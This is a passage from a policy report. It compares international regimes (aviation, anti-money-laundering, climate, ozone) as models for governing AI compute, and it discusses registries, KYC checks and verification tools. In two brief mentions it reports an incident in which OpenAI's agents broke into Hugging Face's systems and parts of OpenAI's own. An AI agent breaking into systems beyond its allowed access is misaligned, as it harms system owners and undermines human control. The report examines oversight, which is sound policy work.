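In the Mexican case the regulator was at fault but the penalty fell on the airlines, which gave them a good reason to press their government for improvements. The penalty was also mild enough to use against a neighbour and major trading partner. Belfield proposes a ban on large chip sales, but a compute body's members could start with a penalty more like Mexico's, such as refusing new cloud contracts while letting existing ones continue.

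Countries sometimes improve without any ban. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that Nigeria's ICAO score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. It is hard to say how much fear of restrictions contributed, as opposed to national pride or ICAO's help.

ICAO has been much less successful where its members' interests differ. Aircraft produce about 2.5% of the world's carbon emissions, and the EU grew so impatient with ICAO's progress that it designed its own emissions scheme to cover foreign airlines. ICAO's members eventually compromised on a scheme that is voluntary until the end of 2026. China and Russia refused to join the voluntary phase, arguing that its targets would unfairly penalise developing countries. ICAO has the same members when it sets safety standards, but every country gains from fewer collisions, while emissions targets cost some countries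 more than others. A standard that slows AI training would probably meet the same resistance.

### A task force with no treaty

FATF has far less legal authority than ICAO. The G7 set it up in the 1980s because drug traffickers were laundering money through banks in many countries, and no government could stop them alone. In her chapter on financial bodies in Microsoft's collection, Christina Parajon Skinner stresses that no treaty created FATF and no parliament approved it. FATF's mandate states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

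FATF's nearly 40 members promise to apply its Recommendations, which set out how governments should detect and prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from finance ministries, central banks and sometimes the police attend its meetings. Countries differ widely in their ability and willingness to enforce such rules, so FATF lets each concentrate on the areas where its own risks are greatest.

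FATF members evaluate one another. The country under review first supplies its laws and regulations, which the evaluators compare with the Recommendations. A team then visits, and the country has to produce evidence that its measures work. Assessing the laws separately from their effectiveness is a sensible precaution, since a country can pass the first test with laws that nobody enforces. FATF publishes the reports. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries and help them improve.

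Since 2010, FATF has kept a "black" list and a "grey" list of countries that fall short of its standards, which it announces three times a year. The lists are officially not coercive, but political scientist Julia Morse explains in her chapter of the same collection that foreign banks typically charge clients from listed countries more and take longer over their transactions. Because banks act on the lists themselves, FATF doesn't have to persuade any government to impose sanctions.

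Morse calls this "extremely effective" in getting countries to comply, citing her own book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She also reports that the Recommendations have spread to 200 economies. Both claims are about whether governments adopt rules, not whether criminals launder less money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of the world's economic output every year, or $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion. That range is so wide that laundering could fall by a third without anyone being able to tell. Similarly, a compute body could count the countries that had adopted its standards long before it could show that AI had become safer.

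The lists also harm honest people. A bank that charges more to everyone from a listed country penalises honest importers along with criminals. Poorer countries are probably more exposed, because they have less money for investigators and so are more likely to fail an evaluation even when acting in good faith. The size of this harm is uncertain, but the designers of a compute list should expect something similar. For example, a country with two AI officials could fail an audit that a richer but less committed country passes.

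### What a G7 compute body could copy

The two organisations differ in almost every respect that a founder would have to decide.

| | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty; standards apply unless a country notifies a difference | No treaty; members make a political commitment |
| Membership | 193 countries, one vote each in the Assembly | Nearly 40 members; about 200 economies have taken up the rules |
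| Making rules | About two years per standard, with time for all members to object | Members agree among themselves, with no ratification |
| Checking | Audits by ICAO, plus separate checks by large markets | Evaluations by other members |
| Sanction | Other governments restrict airlines | Banks raise costs for clients from listed countries |

The Consortium would start more like FATF. The G7 could found it without a treaty, and its members could agree on standards before the rest of the world joined. Morse thinks informal bodies can set standards sooner, and work best among small groups of like-minded countries. Their members don't have to agree on how to define the problem. Governments have negotiated over a general treaty on terrorism for more than 20 years without agreeing on a definition, yet FATF has standards against terrorist financing. A compute threshold could similarly let governments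 start work before they agree on what makes an AI model dangerous.

Rules that are written quickly can still take years to apply. The Basel Committee, a similar group of central banks and regulators, adopted its third set of rules for banks in 2010, and the United States was still finishing its part in 2024. Members of a compute club would likewise have to pass their own laws, and companies that dislike the standards could fight them again then.

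Most countries that follow a small club's rules also had no part in writing them. Only about a fifth of the economies that have taken up FATF's Recommendations are members. Skinner adds that outsiders cannot easily find out who sits in the working groups of such bodies, which makes it easier for special interests to capture them. That risk would be serious in AI, where a handful of companies have both the expertise and the most to gain. A G7 compute body could reduce it by publishing drafts and the names of the people who write them. Better drafting procedures would not solve the harder problem of whether countries outside the club would accept its authority.

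A compute list would also need somebody to act on it. Regulators expect banks to look out for suspicious clients, so banks have a reason to read FATF's lists. Cloud companies have no comparable reason to turn away paying customers from a listed country, so G7 countries would need Know Your Customer laws for cloud companies before a list could have much effect.

### Aircraft have to land somewhere

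Both systems depend on companies needing something from abroad. An international airline must land in other countries, and a bank whose customers trade abroad needs foreign banks to do business with it. An AI developer, however, can train a model at home and offer it to domestic users, including its own government, without asking a foreign regulator for anything.

The FAA's restrictions on Mexico did not apply to domestic Mexican flights, but they may still have made those flights safer, because Mexico had to repair its whole system of oversight to regain its Category 1 rating. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries could work in the same way. If a country's developers wanted foreign customers, its government would need a competent AI regulator, which would also oversee models for the home market. However, a government could apply the international standard only to models for export.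 The auditors would have to refuse to certify such a country, even if every exported model were safe.

Foreign governments can also check an aircraft more easily than an AI model, which can cross a border as a file. The Chicago Convention requires every aircraft on an international flight to carry its certificates of registration and airworthiness, and officials can inspect them when it lands.

Foreign chip suppliers have some influence over their customers, but chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them. An airline, by contrast, needs landing rights for as long as it flies to a country, and a bank needs its foreign partners for every payment. Rented compute is the closest equivalent to landing rights, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time. A compute list would therefore hurt countries that rent most of their compute from abroad. It would have little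 effect on the United States, and its effect on China would be smaller the more chips China owns or makes.

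## What do the climate and ozone treaties offer as models?

A country can burn coal or make refrigerant gases without other countries' permission, much as a developer can train an AI model domestically. Governments have tried to limit both kinds of pollution by treaty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has nearly eliminated the chemicals it was written to control, whereas greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising under the climate agreements. A compute body could still copy the methods that the climate agreements have produced for assessing the science and counting emissions.

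### Two scientific panels

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research itself. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses unpaid authors from among them. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Government delegates must then agree on every line of the summary for policymakers, while the authors check that the wording still matches the chapters. The sixth assessment ran from October 2015 to March 2023.

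A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary will find it hard to dispute later. But governments can also remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the underlying report kept the analysis. Delegates to a similar body for compute might well object to a table of computing clusters by country.

In 2024 the UN's advisers called for a similar group on AI, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports that the Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members by February 2026. The members come from 37 countries, and the panel includes only findings with broad scientific support, as one of its chairs explained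 in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

Unlike the IPCC's reports, the AI panel's reports do not need government approval. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and none has to endorse every point. This makes the panel much faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, less than five months after its members were in place. A compute body could not wait for advice as long as the IPCC's last cycle took. But a government that dislikes the AI panel's findings can more easily say it never agreed to them.

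The preliminary report's discussion of compute focuses mainly on its concentration. By its figures, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is everywhere else. The report also notes that the chip supply chain is concentrated, and suggests that wider access to compute would make countries less vulnerable to suppliers threatening to cut them off.

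The panel took its figures from outside researchers, who can list only the clusters they know about. It also found no standard way to measure AI's environmental effects across the whole life cycle. Even UN-appointed scientists therefore lack the data that a compute registry would collect.

The panel could advise a compute body but could not act as one, because it cannot cover military AI and its job is to inform policy, not prescribe it. In September it published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on how OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its web page, the brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's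 work.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, disputes the claim that the panel's work is purely scientific. He argues that in its report the panel warns about the power of a few companies while promoting infrastructure that countries would probably have to get from them. This is a fair criticism of the panel's advice on building data centres. It applies less to counting clusters, where scientists of different political views could at least agree on a method.

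### How a country counts its emissions

The UN climate convention of 1992 requires every member to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, using comparable methods. The IPCC writes the methods. Countries calculate most entries by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as burning coal, by the emissions per unit of that activity.

Suppose a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of bituminous coal in a year. The IPCC's default values are 25.8 gigajoules of energy per tonne of this coal and 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so the entry is

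10 million t × 25.8 GJ/t × 94.6 kg/GJ ≈ 24.4 million t of carbon dioxide.

Using the default values is the simplest method, known as Tier 1. Under Tier 2 the country uses values for its own coal, and under Tier 3 it uses detailed models or measurements from individual plants. Countries are supposed to use Tier 2 or 3 for their largest sources of emissions, because errors there would matter most.

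The government also makes a second, top-down estimate. It adds up the coal the country mined and imported, subtracts the coal exported or put into storage, and works out the emissions from the rest. The result should roughly match the total reported by power stations and other users. The IPCC's guidelines treat a gap of up to 5% as fairly small, and a larger gap needs an explanation.

Foreign experts then review the inventory. For the coal entry, they might compare the tonnage with energy and trade statistics and ask why the country used a particular value. The government can answer, correct the figure or promise to improve it next time. The experts then publish their report.

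In 2008, the compliance committee of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, suspended Greece from emissions trading for about seven months because the country's system for compiling its emissions figures was inadequate. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is gentler and describes its reviews as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive".

The duties also depend on a country's means. Richer countries submit an inventory every year covering seven gases or groups of gases. Developing countries generally report every two years and may cover only three gases if they need to. The poorest countries and small island states can decide how often to report.

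The climate convention's 1992 list of richer members worked badly as other economies grew. China, which was not on the list, submitted its first inventory in 2004, with figures for 1994. It submitted its second, with figures for 2005, in 2012, when it was already the world's largest emitter.

### The same entry for compute

A compute inventory could use the same steps. Take the cloud company from the earlier example, which owns 120,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A Tier 1 entry would assume that the chips run all year at a default utilisation of 40%:

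120,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is enough for 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. For Tier 2 the company would report its own average utilisation, and for Tier 3 it would add up the work recorded in the cluster's logs. If the true utilisation were 30%, the annual figure would fall by a quarter, but the cluster's capacity would not change. A new registry should therefore start with capacity and treat use as a rough estimate.

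The top-down check would also work for AI chips. Suppose the country makes none itself. Over several years it has imported 500,000, exported 60,000 and scrapped 20,000, so it should have 420,000. If owners declare only 380,000, reviewers would ask about the other 40,000. Those chips might be in clusters too small to report, still in their boxes, or in a hidden cluster, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days.

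This example shows where the climate model fails. An emissions inventory that misses a few per cent is still useful because the atmosphere responds to total emissions. But one cluster missing from a compute inventory may matter more than all the others. Even a 5% gap in this country would be 21,000 chips, enough for the same run in about 138 days. A compute inventory could show how unequally compute is distributed among countries or how much electricity it uses, but it could not assure a rival that nobody was training a dangerous model.

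Reporting modelled on the climate system would ease the confidentiality problem in the Consortium proposal. Under that system, governments collect data from companies and report mostly totals internationally. If a total would reveal one company's figures, they can enter the letter C for "confidential" instead. They report military fuel in a catch-all category, so it can count towards the national total without a separate entry. A compute registry could do the same, so that no international official would need a list of every cluster's location and customers. But other countries would have to trust each government to add up its companies' reports honestly.

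A compute registry should base each country's reporting duties on how much compute it has instead of how rich it is. A country without any large clusters could file a one-line report, while the United States and China would file full reports every year. That would avoid another list of countries that goes out of date.

Climate inventories count emissions in the country where they occur, but list fuel used in international shipping and aviation separately. A chip registry that followed the same general rule would count a cluster in Malaysia toward Malaysia's total, even if a Chinese company rented it. To show who was using rented chips, the registry would need a second table organized by the user's home country.

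Inventories also stop when governments lose interest. The United States missed the deadline for its climate inventory in April 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the climate convention and the IPCC. A compute registry without the United States would leave out three-quarters of the computing power in the panel's figures.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. British scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months later. In September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of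 CFCs by the end of the century.

Each member reports every year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as

production + imports − exports.

A few factories make the chemicals that the ozone treaty controls, so tracking production is easier than counting emissions from every refrigerator. For the same reason, it makes sense for a compute registry to collect chip makers' sales figures.

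The Protocol also restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if it showed that it followed the rules anyway. This resembles Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply.

Negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the members decided that this wasn't feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would have the same difficulty with a car designed using AI. The problem would be larger for AI, because CFCs had only a short list of industrial uses.

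Panels of scientists, economists and engineers, some of them from industry, assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Governments can tighten the rules in response through a procedure called *adjustment*. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the richer countries voting and most of the poorer ones voting. The new limit binds every member six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 governments used adjustment to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

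Adjustment works only for chemicals already in the treaty. To add another, governments need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty could work the same way, with members adjusting a threshold by vote but having to ratify a new power, such as inspection. The voted thresholds would be stricter than aviation rules, because a country that wanted to do something different would have to leave the treaty rather than just announce it.

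The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and, from 1990, a promise of money. The Multilateral Fund pays the agreed extra cost of complying, for instance when a refrigerator factory converts to another gas. Seven richer and seven poorer countries run the fund, which has received more than $4 billion. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed on the fund. The Protocol's limits on trade with non-members also gave them a reason to join, so it is hard to say how much the money achieved alone.

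None of the chip agreements described earlier includes such a precise promise. A compute fund could pay for things with a definite cost, such as training regulators or securing a data centre. Paying countries for the AI they agreed not to develop would be much harder, because nobody could say what it would have been worth.

By 2022 the world had phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled under the Montreal Protocol. In that year's assessment for the UN, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The phase-out also slowed global warming, since CFCs trap heat. All 197 eligible states and the European Union have joined the Protocol.

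Governments could detect violations of the ozone treaty by measuring gases in the air, but a compute body could not detect unreported training this way because training leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists at a US government agency found that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Other researchers used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided illegal factories, and emissions soon fell again.

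### Agreeing first on a framework

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and regular meetings and leaves binding duties to later agreements called protocols. Governments can sign the framework while they disagree about the details. They can also join some protocols and not others.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed this approach for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). The framework would have three aims: to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. Its protocols could cover subjects such as access to AI, public goods and military use.

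They would start with a protocol on safety and security, which sorts AI into four levels of risk:

- Low-risk AI needs no international rules.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk until there are sufficient safety measures.

A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor whether countries apply them. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it must eventually apply to everyone.

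Under a framework treaty, the Consortium's registry, safety standards and work on fair distribution could each have a separate protocol. But countries might then sign only the protocols that benefit them. A poor country could join the distribution protocol and ignore the registry, and the United States could do the opposite. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by putting its limits and its fund in the same agreement.

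Governments moved faster on ozone than on climate. They went from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years, and the Protocol took effect 15 months later. After signing the climate convention in 1992, they needed five years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol, then more than seven to bring it into force. In 2012 they adopted new Kyoto targets for the years up to 2020, but too few countries ratified them in time, so the targets became binding only on the last day of that period, 31 December 2020. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want quick adoption because they see a small chance that AI could pose global risks within a few years. A framework alone would not provide that speed, so its founders would need to finish the first protocol at about the same time as the framework.

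### Is compute more like CFCs or coal?

The ozone negotiators had an easier problem. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes existed or were being developed, and the companies with the best research could expect to sell them. The cost was also low. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By its figures, the United States would have gained even if no other country had cut CFCs.

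Fossil fuels are harder to replace than ozone-depleting chemicals because every economy runs on them and many countries produce them. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for richer countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990.

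The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the CFC industry was, so reporting by manufacturers and limits on trade are realistic. But compute is closer to energy in how people use it. It goes into medical research, chatbots and weapons, and developers know of no way to train a frontier model without it.

Substitutes for CFCs stopped refrigerators from damaging the ozone layer. The closest thing to a substitute for compute is a more efficient algorithm, which instead increases the risk by making dangerous models easier to build.

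The cost of complying with a standard depends on what it requires. Reporting clusters is cheap, and companies recover part of what they spend on good security because it protects their own systems. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. A cap on training would be much more expensive, as a cap on coal is. According to the panel's preliminary report, five American companies were on course to invest about $770 billion in 2026, up from $150 billion in 2023. A government that imposed a cap alone would give up part of the return on such investment while its rivals kept training.

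The Montreal Protocol also reduced countries' fear of acting alone. It could take effect only once countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts while most of the market carried on. By the panel's figures, a compute treaty with the same rule could start without China but not without the United States, which has three quarters of the known computing power.

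## What compute data could an institution collect and check?

A compute institution would need more detailed data than the Montreal Protocol collects on chemicals, because the same chip can process hospital scans one week and train a frontier model the next. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on verifying AI agreements lists three things governments would want to know: where the AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. Compute data can show where the chips are and, to some extent, how people use them, but not what the models can do.

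Companies already hold most of this data because they need it to bill customers and keep their machines running. The difficulty is getting it to someone who can check it.

### From the chip factory to the finished model

New chips are the easiest to count. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023. The designer knows how many chips it ordered, the factory knows how many it made, and the company that builds the servers knows who bought them. Export law requires information about these sales mainly when the chips are going to certain countries. Customs offices also have records, and Ansari cites research that used them to find hidden routes around export controls. But the main customs heading covers all integrated circuits, so customs data alone cannot provide a count of AI chips. Companies keep sales figures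 confidential because the figures would show competitors who is buying chips, how many, and at what price.

The next layer is clusters, whose owners know exactly what they contain. Electricity companies and planning offices know roughly how large they are. The European Union already collects some of this information to save energy. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report every year on matters such as electricity, water and waste heat. At the power draw assumed earlier, 500 kilowatts powers only about 390 AI chips, so the scheme covers much smaller sites than a compute registry would need. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site has. The EU publishes totals, not figures for each site, and it exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. A registry could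 start by adding a few questions to the EU's form, but it would still miss the exempt sites.

The American reporting scheme, which President Trump ended in January 2025, covered clusters directly, but its purpose would have made the data hard to share. In the draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department argued that it needed the reports to support the defence industry. It wanted to know how many American companies could build advanced models, whether military suppliers could rely on those models, and whether the government should stimulate more development. A country is unlikely to hand over data collected to strengthen its own arms makers. Members of a compute body would probably need new laws that allow them to share the data.

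The third layer is customer data, which cloud companies hold. The 2023 executive order included plans for Know Your Customer (KYC) checks by foreign companies that resell American cloud services. According to the Federal Register (2023), resellers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and record the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address and time of each login. These plans lost their legal basis along with the reporting scheme. A later order, reproduced by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), required officials to review everything the government had done under the 2023 order.

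Under other KYC proposals that Ansari describes, a cloud company would check a customer's identity and also find out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the company keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and warn the regulator when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The company would not need to look at the customer's code or data to do this. On the assumptions used earlier, a chip performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 69 million chip-hours. If the warning were set at half the threshold, the company would contact the regulator after about 35 million chip-hours.

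This design is sensible because cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing. But each company sees only its own customers, so someone would have to add up the chip-hours of any customer that uses several companies. Neither KYC nor the Consortium's user reports would cover in-house training, so a registry needs reports from owners as well as from cloud companies.

Only the developer fully knows a training run's size, purpose, data and methods. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. California passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. The American draft rule asked for more, including the results of safety tests, who possessed the model's weights and how the company protected them. Developers have good reason to keep much of this secret, because a rival that learned how a developer had trained its model could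 save years of experiments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state could combine what companies disclose with public powers to check it.

The last layer is inference, where the data is poorest. A company that runs a chatbot knows how much computation its users consume, but that figure would help competitors estimate its sales, and the detailed records contain private conversations. Nobody has good figures for the computation used by models that people download and run themselves. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and many people run small ones on ordinary computers. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing inference in the research literature. An institution could realistically ask only the owners of large clusters how much of their capacity goes to inference.

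### How researchers count compute today

Without such reports, researchers have to work from public information. The OECD's *AI Compute* project counts *cloud regions*, the places where a cloud company has a hub of data centres. For providers with a large share of the world market, it uses public data to identify which regions have hardware suited to AI, then totals them by country. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it. It was designed to show where customers can rent AI chips, which helps a government that wants to know whether its researchers have access to any.

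Counting regions is much less useful for finding large training runs, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. The method also leaves out clusters that a company keeps for its own use.

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chips, which relies largely on revenue figures, includes chips whose location nobody has reported. Epoch's list of known clusters gives more detail about each cluster but misses those their owners have not disclosed.

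The share of AI computing power attributed to the United States and China depends on how it is measured. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found 49 cloud regions with AI chips in the two countries together and 52 in the rest of the world. The two countries therefore have about half of these regions, but they have about 90% of the total performance of known clusters. The first figure describes where people can rent chips, and the second describes where the largest machines are. A registry that collected the number and type of chips in each large cluster would make the second figure more reliable. It would not replace the OECD's work, because a country can host a large cluster that no local researcher is allowed to use.

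### What a declaration can rule out

Suppose that a registry has all the reports it asked for. A company owns 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and reports its use over 90 days. If the registry assumes 40% utilisation, the chips could perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The company declares 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ and inference of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The remaining 4 × 10²⁵ is too little for another run of 10²⁶, so the declaration seems to rule one out.

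However, the 40% is only an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the cluster's true utilisation.

| True utilisation | Work the chips could do (FLOP) | Left after the declared 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | Less than zero: the declaration exceeds capacity |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

At 30% utilisation, the company has declared more work than its chips could have done, perhaps through an innocent mistake such as counting the same job twice. At 50%, the chips could have done all the declared work and an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The dividing line is about 48%, and all of these values are plausible for a real cluster. Utilisation depends on the model, the network and the engineers' skill, so an outsider cannot look it up.

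Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the registry would also need to know which number format the company used for each job before it could calculate what the chips were capable of.

Smaller runs are even harder to rule out. One percentage point of utilisation in this cluster equals about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 90 days. To exclude a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, the registry would need to know utilisation to within about 1.3 points and have no other errors. The problem grows when many clusters are added together. If the world has chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, one point of utilisation across all of them is enough for more than 15 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. National totals are therefore almost useless for finding hidden runs, and any check has to be done on individual clusters.

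The company could also mislabel its work. If the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP reported as inference were a second training run, the totals would still match.

A report on the past 90 days could also come too late, a problem the Consortium proposal shares. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a government that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model has not been warned in time. Monthly reports would help somewhat, and advance declarations would help more if someone could check during the 90 days whether the company was keeping to them.

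Declarations are still useful because a company that files a false report takes a legal risk it would not take by staying silent.

### Narrowing the gap

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. It mentions two approaches: controlling the movement of hardware and changing how chips are designed. Tracking hardware relies mostly on existing tools. Redesigning chips would make it possible to answer harder questions, but it would take much longer.

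Ansari rated 20 tools on a four-point scale. A tool is "currently deployable" if a working version exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and it is "speculative" if it is only an idea. The table applies some of these ratings to the example.

| Tool | What it could establish about the 100,000 chips | Ansari's rating |
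|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips the company should have | Near-term |
| Inspection | Whether the chips are there | Currently deployable |
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Currently deployable |
| KYC | Who the customers are | Near-term |
| Electricity data | Roughly how busy the cluster was | Currently deployable for rough estimates |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where each chip is | Near-term |
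| On-chip metering | How much computation each chip did | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether a training run matches its description | Requires R&D |

A registry and an inspection together would establish the number of chips. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to forge. Tiny, accidental differences between chips could serve as fingerprints, though Ansari notes that this technique needs further research. An inspector could then check a random sample of the 100,000 chips against the registry. Inspections are the most mature form of verification, although the strictest kind, which would involve continuous monitoring and taking some chips apart, is not yet practical. Inspections also take a lot of staff time, and an inspector who only visits can't tell what the chips did beforehand.

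Location checks would reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had left the region, but not which building it was in.

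The power company also holds electricity data, so the registry would not depend entirely on the owner for it. At the power draw assumed earlier, the example's chips would use about 128 megawatts, or 275 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days, before cooling. If the meter showed much less, the chips were probably idle for part of the time, and 50% utilisation would be hard to believe. A reading close to 275 gigawatt-hours would show that the chips were busy, but busy chips can still spend much of their time waiting for data. The registry could therefore use electricity data to catch some false declarations, but not to confirm that a declaration is accurate. Ansari also found no published study of how often this method would misclassify other work as AI training.

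Software can help to identify what computers are being used for. In one set of experiments that Ansari reports, a program recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. Suppose that a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs, and the program is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs, but also about 50 of the other jobs, and someone would have to investigate all of these roughly 60 jobs. The researchers also tested the program on cooperative users, and nobody has shown that it works when a user tries to mislead it.

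The most direct answer to the utilisation problem is a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and they are not secure enough to convince a suspicious government. One proposed design would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip to count its work and enforce an expiring licence like the Pause Button's. By the designer's figures, ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, though Ansari suspects that protecting them against tampering would take more space. Another design uses a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that goes into and out of the AI chip.

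With reliable meters, the registry could measure computing use instead of estimating it. If the meters in the example recorded 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would have to explain the missing 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the registry could be confident that these chips had not completed an extra run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The registry would still have to trust the company's description of the declared work.

Proof of training is meant to check a developer's account of a training run. During the run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model and a record of the data used since the last copy. A verifier picks a few of the intervals between copies at random, repeats the training for each and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. It would be hard for a developer to invent records that pass this check. But current methods are not provably secure, and the verifier needs to see the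 model and data, which the developer wants to keep secret. One proposal is to run the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip devices would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be in common use between 2032 and 2034. Governments could insist on such devices while chip manufacturing remains concentrated, but that concentration could erode by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumption, or by about 2036 on the optimistic one. The ratings are one person's reading of published research, and companies or intelligence agencies may have privately made more progress or discovered more problems.

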